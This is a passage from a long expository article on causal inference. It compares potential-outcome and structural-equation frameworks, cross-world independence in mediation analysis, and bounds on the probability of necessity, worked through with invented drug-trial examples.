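The first expression contains the covariates as they are, because ignorability lets the analyst use the outcomes of people with the same covariates who received $t$. The second contains the covariates as they would have been under $t$. The two are identical if $T$ doesn't cause $X$. Otherwise, their distributions generally differ, except in cases such as when $X$ makes no difference to $Y$.

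The problem doesn't arise in a clinical trial, where researchers record the covariates before treatment, but it can arise with habits such as smoking. In another of De Lara's examples, a gene affects both smoking and health, while smoking damages health both directly and by raising blood pressure. If the direct damage is 1 point and the damage through blood pressure is 2, an analyst who assumes ignorability given both the gene and blood pressure finds a loss of 1 point, whereas the SCM gives a loss of 3.

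Some users of potential outcomes would refuse to analyse the hiring example. Holland's principle of "no causation without manipulation" implies that sex is not a treatment, since nobody can assign it. Some researchers also take the principle to mean that covariates must precede treatment. De Lara replies that the mathematics allows such an analysis, and that published studies have combined potential outcomes with ignorability to study the effects of sex and race. Weinberger adds that the frameworks don't determine what to conclude about such variables.

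The example doesn't show that the frameworks conflict, either. The structural analyst can obtain the second analyst's answer by fixing experience as well as sex:

$$E[Y_{T=1,\,X=x} - Y_{T=0,\,X=x}] = \beta = 1.$$

The two analysts gave different meanings to "if this applicant had been a man". According to De Lara, some researchers define potential outcomes as the results of interventions in the true SCM, and then have to derive ignorability from its graph. Others impose ignorability on the potential outcomes directly, and the assumption helps determine what the counterfactual means. Pearl takes the first approach when he equates $Y_t$ with $Y_{T=t}$, but no theorem requires others to do the same. The lookup construction does give an SCM for the second analyst's potential outcomes, but that SCM falsely implies that sex has no effect on experience.

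Even when $T$ doesn't cause $X$, the theorem guarantees only that the marginal laws agree. The joint laws can still differ, as in the earlier example with sign-changing noise.

### Frameworks, models and assumptions

A framework is a language for describing causes and effects. A model is one particular description in that language, and a set of assumptions picks out the models that satisfy them. Underspecification depends on the assumptions, because it means that they allow more than one joint law. Users of either framework can assume a little or a lot, as the trial shows:

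| Framework | Assumptions, together with the trial's recovery rates | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Potential outcomes | a coin toss decides treatment | 0–30% |
| Potential outcomes | a coin toss decides treatment, and the drug harms nobody | 0% |
| SCM | the graph is $T \to Y$ and the noise terms are independent | 0–30% |
| SCM | the severity-score equation is correct | 0% |

In the second row, a user of potential outcomes specifies the full joint distribution without writing an equation, because fixing one cell determines the other three.

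In the third row, an SCM user leaves the equation for recovery unspecified and considers every SCM that fits the graph and the data. The range is the same as in the first row because the lookup construction provides an SCM for every coupling. Balke and Pearl also worked with whole classes of SCMs when they calculated their bounds.

One remaining formal difference is which counterfactuals have an answer. Each SCM in such a class defines a patient's outcome under every intervention, even if the user doesn't know which SCM is correct. A potential-outcome model can omit an outcome, as an experimenter might do for people forced to join the job programme. This difference doesn't affect the trial, where both frameworks give every patient an outcome with the drug and one without it.

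### Whether any contrast is left

If users of either framework can assume as much or as little as they like, the contrast between the two might seem to disappear. Calling potential-outcome models less committal than SCMs would then seem to describe how cautious their users are rather than a difference between the frameworks.

De Lara attributes the important differences within causal research to the level of causation people study and how they use their models. On this view, the remaining contrast is one of purpose. Assumptions that yield the marginal laws are enough to determine whether a treatment works, but determining what it did for Alice also requires choosing a joint law, and a fully specified SCM is one way to do that. Markus, whom Weinberger quotes with approval, similarly describes SCM users as building general models for many purposes and potential-outcome users as representing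 specific events in a specific study.

Purposes matter in practice because people can choose a joint law without noticing. De Lara revisits an analysis of how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, affects financial assets. The earlier researchers estimated the average effect for people at each level of wealth they would have without eligibility. That quantity depends on the joint law, and their model implied rank preservation, though they didn't mention it. De Lara estimates the marginal laws once and combines them in three ways, with ranks preserved, reversed or only loosely related. The effect at a given level of wealth depends on which combination is right.

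The reply reduces the contrast to a generalisation about how people work, with exceptions on both sides. Neyman had no structural equations when he introduced potential outcomes, yet he set the correlation between a plot's two potential yields to 1.

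## Independence within one world and across worlds

The recovery rates in the original trial leave one number undetermined, the share of patients the treatment helped. Models with more variables leave more numbers undetermined, and an assumption can determine some of them but not others. Two researchers can draw the same causal graph and still disagree about which counterfactual questions can be answered with it.

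Suppose again that the drug breaks fevers, but that it now also promotes recovery in some other way. The graph then has the arrows $T \to M$, $M \to Y$ and $T \to Y$, where $M=1$ if the fever breaks. A variable on the way from treatment to outcome, like $M$, is a *mediator*. A randomised trial gives these results:

| | Fever breaks | Recovery if it breaks | Recovery if it persists | Overall recovery |
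|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Without the drug | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The overall recovery rates are the same as in the original trial. Let $M_t$ be a patient's fever status under treatment $t$, and let $Y_{t,m}$ be the outcome if the treatment were $t$ and the fever status were $m$.

### One graph, two models

The epidemiologist James Robins proposed the weaker reading of such a graph in 1986. It goes by the name of *finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph*, or FFRCISTG. (The trees are event trees, which Robins used instead of causal graphs.) For each pair of values $t$ and $m$, it assumes that three variables are mutually independent:

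$$T, \qquad M_t, \qquad Y_{t,m}.$$

All three belong to one hypothetical world, in which the treatment is $t$ and the fever status is $m$. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen therefore call it the single-world model in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014).

Pearl's reading is the *nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors*, or NPSEM-IE. This is an SCM with independent noise terms and unspecified equations:

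$$T := f_T(U_T), \qquad M := f_M(T, U_M), \qquad Y := f_Y(T, M, U_Y).$$

In terms of potential outcomes, it makes three whole collections mutually independent:

$$T, \qquad (M_0, M_1), \qquad (Y_{0,0},\, Y_{0,1},\, Y_{1,0},\, Y_{1,1}).$$

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, show where the difference comes from. The equations give $M_{t'} = f_M(t', U_M)$ and $Y_{t,m} = f_Y(t, m, U_Y)$. Because $U_M$ and $U_Y$ are independent, so are these two variables, whatever values we choose for $t$, $t'$ and $m$. If $t = t'$, the single-world model agrees. If not, we have an extra assumption:

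$$Y_{t,m} \perp M_{t'} \quad \text{for } t \neq t'.$$

This is *cross-world independence*, usually written $Y(a,m) \perp M(a')$. For the drug, it implies that patients whose fever would break without treatment are just as likely as others to recover if they take the drug and their fever breaks.

Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians new to causal models often consider the assumption of independent errors mild, because it looks like a standard assumption in regression. Many of them consider the absence of unmeasured confounding a very strong assumption, although independent errors imply it and much more.

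The example has seven yes-or-no variables ($T$, two versions of $M$ and four of $Y$), so specifying their joint distribution takes $2^7 - 1 = 127$ numbers. The trial supplies only seven: the share treated, two fever rates and four recovery rates.

| Assumptions | Numbers needed for the joint law | Left open by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 120 |
| Single-world model | 113 | 106 |
| Independent errors | 19 | 12 |

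Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020) report in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* that adding a fourth yes-or-no variable widens the gap between the two models from 94 to 32,423. Conditional ignorability restricts the joint law far less than either model does. If we treat $M$ as the treatment and $T$ as a covariate, the separate form of conditional ignorability removes four of the 127 numbers, and the joint form removes six.

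### What independent errors leave open

The stronger model still leaves twelve numbers open, because cross-world independence only relates fever in one world to recovery in another. It doesn't determine the joint distribution of $M_0$ and $M_1$, which was also open when the drug worked only through fever. The drug could break a fever that would otherwise have persisted in 25% to 50% of patients, and prolong a fever that would otherwise have broken in 0% to 25%. One of the twelve numbers fixes both shares, and the other eleven fix the joint distribution of the four versions of $Y$.

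The share of patients harmed is therefore still undetermined. At one extreme, nobody is harmed: the drug never prolongs a fever, anyone who would recover with a persistent fever would also recover if it broke, and anyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it at the same fever status. At the other extreme, the drug breaks fevers in 50% of patients and prolongs them in 25%, and the patients who do badly with the drug are, as far as possible, those who would do well without it. The drug then harms 30% of patients. Both cases have independent errors and fit the trial, so the range is 0% to 30%, the same as without data on fever. In the earlier fever example, the graph lowered the upper limit to 20%, but only because the drug worked through fever alone.

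### Splitting the nodes of a graph

Richardson (2013), in *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)*, presented a method he developed with Robins for drawing the weaker assumptions. In the hospital example from earlier, age $X$ affects both treatment $T$ and recovery $Y$, so the arrows are $X \to T$, $X \to Y$ and $T \to Y$. Drawing the *single-world intervention graph* for this example takes two steps.

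1. Split the treatment node in two. The random half, $T$, is the treatment the doctors would have chosen, and it keeps the arrow from $X$. The fixed half, $t$, is the treatment we impose, and it takes over the arrow to $Y$.
2. Relabel whatever lies downstream of $t$ as a potential outcome. Here $Y$ becomes $Y_t$.

The result is

$$T \leftarrow X \to Y_t \leftarrow t.$$

The only path between $T$ and $Y_t$ runs through $X$, so the two are independent among patients of the same age, which is the separate form of conditional ignorability. The joint form can't be checked this way, because setting $t=1$ produces one graph and setting $t=0$ another, so $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ never appear together. Richardson's lecture slides describe each graph as representing a different margin.

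For the drug and the fever, we split both $T$ and $M$:

$$T \qquad\quad t \to M_t \qquad\quad m \to Y_{t,m} \leftarrow t$$

The two copies of $t$ are one node, written twice to fit on a line. Paths through a fixed node don't create dependence, because a constant can't carry information from one variable to another. Nothing else connects $T$, $M_t$ and $Y_{t,m}$, so they are mutually independent, which is exactly the single-world model. No such graph contains both $M_0$ and $Y_{1,m}$.

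The method can reveal independences that are hard to see in the original graph. Wang and colleagues use it to derive an independence from a graph that Pearl had said did not imply it.

### The natural direct effect

The drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points, and we might ask how much of that has nothing to do with fever. The *natural direct effect* compares two outcomes for each patient. In both, the patient's fever status is what it would have been without the drug, but only in the first does the patient take the drug:

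$$E[Y_{1,M_0}] - E[Y_{0,M_0}] = E[Y_{1,M_0}] - E[Y_0].$$

Robins and Sander Greenland defined this quantity in 1992 as the *pure* direct effect, and Pearl later called it the *natural* direct effect. Pearl connects it with a court opinion on employment discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

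The trial gives $E[Y_0] = 0.5$. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out the derivation of the other term so that each assumption is visible:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) &= \sum_m P(Y_{1,m}=1 \mid M_0=m)\,P(M_0=m)\\
&= \sum_m P(Y_{1,m}=1)\,P(M_0=m) && \text{(cross-world)}\\
&= \sum_m P(Y=1 \mid T=1, M=m)\,P(M=m \mid T=0) && \text{(single-world)}.
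\end{aligned}$$

The last line is Pearl's *mediation formula*. In the example it gives $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The natural direct effect is therefore 10 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the drug's effect go through fever.

Under the single-world model, the second line is unavailable. We know how common each value of $M_0$ and of $Y_{1,m}$ is, but not how often they occur together. Applying the Fréchet bounds to each term of the sum gives

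$$\sum_m \max\{0,\; P(M_0=m) + P(Y_{1,m}=1) - 1\} \;\le\; P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) \;\le\; \sum_m \min\{P(M_0=m),\; P(Y_{1,m}=1)\}.$$

The lower limit is $0 + 0.3 = 0.3$ and the upper limit is $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The direct effect could thus be anything from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 40. Three populations that fit the trial illustrate the range. Each consists of two equal groups, patients whose fever would break without the drug and patients whose fever would persist:

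| | First group's recovery if they took the drug and their fever broke | Second group's recovery if they took the drug and their fever persisted | $P(Y_{1,M_0}=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Cross-world independence | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Highest | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Robins and colleagues call these bounds sharp. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, accept only that they are valid, because adding sharp bounds for separate terms doesn't always give a sharp bound for the sum. With a single yes-or-no mediator, the bounds are sharp, because we can reach either end by choosing the joint distribution of $M_0$, $Y_{1,0}$ and $Y_{1,1}$ and making all the other variables independent, which satisfies every single-world assumption. With two successive mediators, however, Breum and colleagues found cases in which such bounds extended beyond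 bounds based on weaker assumptions, which couldn't happen if they were sharp.

Independent errors don't always determine a natural direct effect either. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a study that randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and 552 to a booklet of tips. Suppose the workshops raise people's confidence, which helps them find work and also directly improves their mental health. To find out how much of the effect on mental health goes through finding work, we would combine the mental health people would have after the workshops with the employment status they would have had after the booklet. The first depends on their confidence after the workshops and the second on their confidence after the booklet, so we would need the joint law of these two confidence levels. Independent errors don't determine that law, just as they don't determine the joint law of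 $M_0$ and $M_1$. Researchers call a variable like confidence a *recanting witness* because it would have to take different values in different parts of the calculation.

### Why no experiment on these variables can decide

If doctors could control fever as well as the drug, they could randomise both in a four-arm trial. Each arm would give the recovery rate for one $Y_{t,m}$, which they could compare with the rate among patients in the original trial who had that treatment and fever status. A mismatch would reveal a hidden common cause of fever and recovery and refute both models. The four arms would also measure the *controlled* direct effect, the drug's effect when everyone has the same fever status. In the example, this effect is 10 points whether all the fevers break or all persist.

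But the four-arm trial would give the same results in all three populations in the table. For instance, the arm in which everybody takes the drug and has their fever broken mixes patients whose fever would have broken anyway with patients whose fever would have persisted, and its recovery rate is 80% in all three. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that randomising the mediator also prevents us from seeing the treatment's effect on it.

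To observe $Y_{1,M_0}$ directly, doctors would have to withhold the drug from a patient, record the fever status, and then start again with the same patient, giving the drug and reproducing that fever status. This is possible only if the first round has no lasting effect, as in a few crossover trials, where each patient receives the treatments one after another. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as another case.

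A four-arm trial that found no mismatch might still make cross-world independence more credible. Robins and colleagues concede that it almost certainly would for a Bayesian, but they think investigators should ask how the data came about.

### The case for each model

Shpitser and colleagues note that independent errors arise naturally in a closed system. If someone simulates every variable in turn, computing each from its direct causes and a fresh random draw, the result is an NPSEM-IE. Pearl has also argued for cross-world independence as the assumption needed to link two feasible experiments, one on the drug's effect on fever and one on the joint effect of drug and fever on recovery. According to Wang and colleagues, equations also express assumptions as claims about a process, which people may find easier to judge than abstract statements of independence.

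Some have argued that it is hard to imagine a realistic process that satisfies the single-world model but not independent errors. Robins and colleagues answer with a hypothetical study of river blindness. In it, a trial gives the drug ivermectin at random to some people in a poor region, while others nearby can buy it in shops. Ivermectin sometimes damages sight because the larvae it kills provoke an immune reaction in the eye. Only people in the trial have access to a clinic that treats this reaction. $T$ is being in the trial, $M$ is taking ivermectin and $Y$ is poor vision.

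Some people are more willing than others to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial, willingness affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on vision, because there is no clinic to use. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who gets ivermectin, because ivermectin is assigned at random. Neither world has confounding on its own, but the people who would take ivermectin outside the trial are the same people who would use the clinic inside it.

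In an invented example, half the people are willing, and outside the trial only they take ivermectin. Without ivermectin, 40% of people end up with poor vision. Ivermectin lowers this to 30%, or to 10% for willing people who have the clinic. Among people with the clinic, the trial would show poor vision in 20% of those given ivermectin and 40% of the others, so the mediation formula gives $P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. The true value is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.25$. Since 35% have poor vision outside the trial, the formula attributes a reduction of 5 percentage points to the clinic when the true reduction is 10, and a four-arm trial would not reveal the error.

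A defender of independent errors can reply that the analyst should have added willingness to the graph, or at least a link between the noise terms for $M$ and $Y$. Robins and colleagues agree that the graph with the link is correct under both models, but it would not show that the data are enough to determine the controlled direct effects. They also conclude that "this is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until we specify which model the graph represents. The reply also assumes that the analyst knows about willingness, which no experiment on $T$, $M$ and $Y$ would reveal.

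In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) give one motive for the single-world model as the desire for transparent and testable assumptions, which Dawid shares. Shpitser and colleagues describe the model as "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative". We can define $Y_{1,M_0}$ in it, but we are guaranteed an exact answer only to questions that experiments on the variables in the graph could in principle settle. Someone who wants to know the effects of interventions does not need the stronger model's extra assumptions, since the single-world model already determines all of these effects from the distribution of the variables in the graph.

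### Splitting the treatment

Pearl has used stories about new treatments to argue that natural direct effects matter in practice. In Robins and colleagues' version, nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale, and we want to predict how many heart attacks smokers would have if they all switched. We have data from a trial in which some smokers quit. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins don't affect blood pressure. The answer is then $P(Y_{1,M_0}=1)$, where $T=1$ is smoking and $M$ is high blood pressure.

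Robins and colleagues point out that nobody in this story intervenes on blood pressure. The intervention removes the nicotine. They therefore split smoking into two treatments, nicotine $N$ and everything else $O$. In the existing data, the two always go together, because people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or don't smoke. In the new graph, $N$ affects only $M$, and $O$ affects $Y$ directly but not $M$. Under the single-world model for this larger graph,

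$$P(Y_{N=0,\,O=1}=1) = \sum_m P(Y=1 \mid T=1, M=m)\,P(M=m \mid T=0).$$

The right-hand side is the mediation formula again, but the left-hand side now describes something people can do. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can test the prediction. If the fever drug had two ingredients, one acting only on fever and the other only in other ways, a trial could give patients only the second, and the formula predicts that 60% of them would recover.

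Splitting can also expose the problem in the river blindness study, by separating the clinic from the rest of the trial. If an aid organisation opened clinics outside the trial, 25% of people there would have poor vision, instead of the 30% that the formula predicts. They would have to decide about ivermectin before hearing of the clinic, because the news might otherwise change their decision. This experiment reveals the cross-world error because it manipulates a variable that the original graph left out.

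Researchers now call such quantities *separable effects*. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) applies them to studies in which one kind of event can prevent another. The paper's key assumption may fail if the mediator and the events have an unmeasured common cause. Researchers can't verify the assumption with existing data, but they could with a future trial that assigns the components separately.

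Not every treatment has suitable parts. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery, with walking speed as the mediator. The surgeon's skill and the quality of the artificial knee are separate components, but both are likely to affect walking speed, so neither isolates the direct effect. Even when suitable parts exist, the mediator and the outcome may share unmeasured causes. Breum and colleagues prove that, in that case, the sharp bounds on a separable direct effect are the same as those on the natural direct effect.

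Breum and colleagues analyse a trial that assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat or avoid peanuts. Among the 530 infants in their analysis, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator is whether the ratio of two antibodies was above average. If there are no unmeasured common causes, an estimated 6.6 points of the 11.8-percentage-point difference don't go through this ratio, and the estimate is the same for natural and separable effects. Breum and colleagues think the natural effect may be ill-defined here, because it is unclear how anyone would set an infant's antibody ratio.

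### Living without cross-world independence

Researchers can also check how sensitive a result is to the assumption of cross-world independence, instead of computing the widest possible range. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies* (2026) does this for studies with repeated treatments and several mediators. The analyst specifies a difference between two average outcomes that would be equal under cross-world independence, and recomputes the effect. A difference of zero gives the usual formula. The analyst can't learn the right difference from the data, so they try a range of plausible values.

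Another approach is to estimate a different quantity. A *randomised interventional effect* is defined by giving each patient a fever status drawn at random from the distribution that would occur without the drug, instead of the patient's own $M_0$. The draw is independent of everything else by design, so single-world assumptions suffice, and the answer in the example is 60%. But Miles shows that the corresponding indirect effect can be positive even if the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose that some patients recover only if their fever breaks, but the drug breaks fevers only in other patients, whose recovery doesn't depend on it. Nobody then benefits through fever. But drawing fever status at random from the distribution with the drug, rather than without it, assigns broken fevers to more of the patients who need them, so the recovery rate rises.

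Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, keep the original question and propose turning it into a single-world one with a *susceptibility marker*, a characteristic that people have before treatment and that treatment doesn't affect. In one of their examples, a vaccine can affect the risk of heart inflammation either by preventing infection or in other ways. Suppose that people without the marker never become infected, vaccinated or not, and that people with it always become infected if unvaccinated. The marker then coincides with $M_0$. We can therefore replace $Y_{1,M_0}$ with $Y_{1,1}$ for people who have the marker and $Y_{1,0}$ for people who don't, neither of which combines two worlds, and average over the two groups.

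The conditions imply that vaccination can prevent an infection but never cause one. The equivalent for the fever drug requires a marker for fevers that would persist without treatment, and a drug that never prolongs a fever that would otherwise have broken. The second requirement, a restriction on $M_0$ and $M_1$ that even independent errors don't impose, narrows the single-world range for $P(Y_{1,M_0}=1)$ from 30–90% to 45–85%. If doctors could also measure the marker, and fever and recovery had no hidden common cause among treated patients with the same marker value, the trial would determine this probability exactly. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

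## Answering singular questions when the joint law is unknown

A patient in the invented trial took the drug and recovered. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that such a patient would have stayed ill without it:

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid T=1,\, Y=1).$$

Wu and Wang describe it as a probabilistic version of the legal "but-for" test of whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. According to *Causes of Effects* (2021), epidemiologists have long wanted to estimate the same quantity to find out how likely it is that an exposure caused a particular case of disease.

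In the trial, the coin toss is independent of the potential outcomes, so PN is the share of patients the drug helps divided by the 70% who recover with it. The drug helps between 20% and 50% of patients, and so

$$\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 29\% \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%.$$

Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The trial cannot settle the question by that standard, however many patients it enrols.

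Other trials do settle it. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the recovery rates with and without treatment and $p_1 > p_0$, the lower limit on PN is $1 - p_0/p_1$. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) points out that this limit is above 50% whenever the treatment more than doubles the rate. Among people like Ann, 30% recovered from their headaches with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is at least 60%. PN can also exceed 50% when the rate less than doubles. The drug in our trial multiplies the recovery rate by only 1.4, yet PN could be as high as 71%. A court that insisted on a doubled rate would therefore reject some claims that are more likely true than not.

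Neyman's $r$, the correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes, shows what the verdict depends on. In this trial,

$$\text{PN} \approx 0.50 - 0.33\,r.$$

The drug is more likely than not to have made the difference only if $r$ is negative, meaning patients who would recover with the drug are less likely than others to recover without it. Anyone with good reason to rule that out can answer "no" without knowing the joint law exactly.

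Knowing how the drug works can narrow the range. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* derives limits that use a mediator, and we can do the same for the earlier example in which the drug works only by breaking fevers. Suppose this patient's fever broke. The drug made the difference only if the fever would have persisted without it, which is true of 44–56% of patients whose fever breaks with the drug. The patient must also be someone who would have stayed ill if the fever had persisted, which is true of 67–100% of those who recover when it breaks. Multiplying the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range of 30% to 56%, which is much narrower than before but still includes 50%.

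### Combining a trial with hospital records

Now suppose the patient took the drug at the hospital, where doctors choose whom to treat. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) derives the sharp bounds on PN from experimental and observational data together.

The trial tells us what share of all patients would stay ill without the drug, $P(Y_0=0)$. These patients fall into three groups:

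- untreated patients who stayed ill, whom we can count in the records;
- treated patients who stayed ill and would have done so anyway;
- treated patients who recovered but would otherwise have stayed ill, the group we want.

The second group could include none or all of the treated patients who stayed ill. Subtracting the first two groups from the total, and dividing by the share of patients who took the drug and recovered, gives

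$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{P(Y_0=0) - P(Y=0)}{P(T=1,Y=1)}\right\} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(Y_0=0) - P(T=0,Y=0)}{P(T=1,Y=1)}\right\}.$$

The formula requires that consistency hold and that the trial and the records describe the same population, but no assumption about how the doctors choose. The two hospitals from earlier examples, which each treat half of their patients, show that these choices can be informative.

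| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who recover | 80% | 90% |
| Untreated patients who recover | 40% | 70% |
| Treated patients who would recover without the drug | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of necessity | 25–50% | 67–78% |

If a patient at the first hospital took the drug and recovered, there is at most an even chance that the drug caused the recovery. At the second hospital, the drug probably did cause it, because doctors there mostly give the drug to people who would do badly without it. The second hospital's records also show that the drug helps at least 30% of all patients, which raises the lower limit on PN for the patient in the trial from 29% to 43%.

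The weak point is the assumption that both sources describe the same population. People who volunteer for trials may be healthier or sicker than hospital patients. If 45% of the first hospital's patients would have recovered without the drug, instead of the trial's 50%, the range would be 38–63% and would no longer settle the question. Comparing the trial with the hospital's records would reveal only a large mismatch. Of all patients at this hospital, 20% go untreated and recover and 30% go untreated and stay ill, so the trial would contradict the records only if it put the recovery rate without the drug below 20% or above 70%.

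Covariates can narrow the range too. Dawid and colleagues consider records that include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, both when we know the covariates of the person in question and when we don't. At the first hospital, the doctors' choices depend only on age. If we know of the patient's recovery but not their age, we can average the bounds for the two age groups over the treated patients, which narrows the range from 25–50% to 25–44%. If we also know that the patient is young, the range is 22–33%. If we know that the patient is old, the range widens to 40–100%.

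The ranges do not contradict each other, because each describes a different group of patients. So "the probability that the drug cured this patient" depends on what else we take into account about the patient.

*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) reports that Kuroki and Cai used a study of 192 breast-cancer patients to calculate Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share helped, that is, the share of patients for whom treatment would be both necessary and sufficient. Adding covariates lowered the upper bound from 23.7% to 16.8%. The lower bound remained at zero, so the data didn't establish that treatment made the difference for any patient.

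### Assuming no harm, or independence

Someone who needs a single number has to add an assumption about the joint law. These are three that would fix it in the trial:

| Assumption | What it implies about patients | Probability of necessity | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | the drug never prevents a recovery | 29% | 0% |
| Independent outcomes | how a patient does with the drug is no guide to how they would do without it | 50% | 15% |
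| Reversed ranks | patients who would do best without the drug do worst with it | 71% | 30% |

*Monotonicity* assumes that the treatment harms no one, so the "harmed" cell of the four-cell table is zero and the margins determine the other three. For a yes-or-no outcome and a drug that raises the recovery rate, it is the same assumption as rank preservation, and both give the severity-score model. For outcomes on a scale, the two assumptions differ. Everyone might gain from a treatment, but by such different amounts that their ranking changes, so monotonicity alone doesn't determine the joint law.

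Monotonicity is easiest to defend for a treatment with no plausible way of doing harm. But many drugs have serious side effects, and an average benefit isn't evidence that everyone escapes them. Data can refute the assumption, as the non-carriers' results did in the genetic-marker example. Finding no harmed group in the records doesn't confirm it, though, since researchers may not have measured the characteristic that identifies the people harmed.

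In a lawsuit over whether a chemical caused a disease, monotonicity is the assumption that the chemical never protects anybody from the disease. This assumption surprisingly favours the manufacturer, because it makes the probability of necessity as low as the data allow. If the chemical did protect some people, it would have to cause more cases among others to produce the same overall rates. A larger share of the exposed people with the disease would then have it because of the chemical.

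If the two outcomes are *independent*, knowing that the patient recovered with the drug doesn't help us predict how they would have done without it. The answer is then the share of all patients who stay ill without the drug, 50%. Independence is hard to believe for most illnesses, because someone who is young and otherwise healthy is more likely to recover with or without the drug.

We could assume instead that the outcomes are independent among patients of the same age. With the recovery rates from the hospital example (90% and 70% for the young, 50% and 30% for the old), the share helped is

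$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.3) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.7) = 0.31,$$

and the probability of necessity is $0.31/0.7$, or 44%. If we assume independence among patients with the same marker status, it is 56%. All three versions fit the trial's overall results, so "assume independence" is an incomplete instruction until somebody says which characteristics to hold fixed. The choice can also change the verdict.

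An option that assumes less is to specify how strongly the outcomes are related and try a range of values. Wu and Wang list this among the available strategies, along with monotonicity and independence. For example, assuming only that $r$ is not negative gives a range of 29% to 50%. But even this assumption can fail. In the marker example, if the outcomes are independent within each group, $r$ is about −0.17, because carriers do better than non-carriers with the drug and worse without it.

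### Choosing the joint law openly

De Lara recommends treating the joint law as a choice and keeping it separate from everything the data can determine. His procedure, which he calls *normalisation*, gives each person one score per treatment. Scores for any one treatment follow a standard normal distribution. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each treatment $t$, estimate the non-decreasing function $\psi(\cdot \mid t)$ that turns a standard normal score into an outcome with the right distribution. A score at the 90th percentile becomes an outcome at the 90th percentile for that treatment. Data determine this function.
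2. Choose how a person's scores $E_t$ under different treatments are related. The simplest way is to choose their correlation. Data have no bearing on this step.
3. Calculate the potential outcomes, $Y_t = \psi(E_t \mid t)$.

The correlation doesn't change the distribution of either score, so it can't affect the marginal laws. A correlation of 1 preserves ranks and −1 reverses them. In the trial, a patient recovers with the drug if $E_1$ is in the top 70% of scores, and without it if $E_0$ is in the top 50%. Correlations of 1, 0 and −1 reproduce the three rows of the table above, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a probability of necessity of about 40%.

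Even with a correlation of 1, where one score determines the other exactly, we can't say for certain whether a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it, because 70% of patients recover with the drug and only 50% recover without it. De Lara distinguishes this uncertainty, which the marginal laws impose, from the uncertainty an analyst introduces by choosing a weaker correlation.

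Analysts who fit structural equations directly carry out the first two steps at once, so they have to fit a new equation for each joint law they try. If the equation is very flexible, such as an unconstrained neural network, several joint laws may fit the data equally well, and which one the analysts end up with then depends on arbitrary details of the fitting process.

De Lara applied normalisation to the data on 401(k) pension plans mentioned earlier. The data consist of 9,915 records, each with a person's eligibility for a plan, net financial assets and nine covariates that eligibility is assumed not to affect. Dance and Bloem-Reddy had used them to estimate

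$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid Y_0 = y],$$

the average gain from eligibility among people who would have assets of $y$ without it.

De Lara estimated $\psi$ from 7,000 of the records and then tried three ways of relating the scores of people with the same covariates: preserved ranks, reversed ranks, and a positive correlation of about 0.61. He repeated the whole procedure on ten resampled versions of the data. With preserved ranks, the result resembled Dance and Bloem-Reddy's, and the gain was largest for people who would be wealthiest without eligibility. Reversed ranks gave the opposite trend, and the positive correlation gave a pattern different from both.

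Some of this sensitivity is arithmetic. The quantity equals $E[Y_1 \mid Y_0=y] - y$, so the gain rises with wealth only if each extra dollar of assets without eligibility goes with, on average, more than one extra dollar of assets with eligibility. If the two amounts were unrelated, the gain would fall by a dollar for every extra dollar of $y$. An analyst who assumes a weak enough relationship between them will therefore always find that poorer people gain more.

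De Lara concludes that the data can't establish that the wealthy gain most, although someone may believe it. One could object that the three assumptions are not equally credible, because it is hard to see why eligibility would leave the people who would otherwise save most with the least. That is a good reason to set reversed ranks aside, but it doesn't establish perfect rank preservation, and the correlation of 0.61 isn't far-fetched. De Lara allows that practitioners may still always prefer rank preservation.

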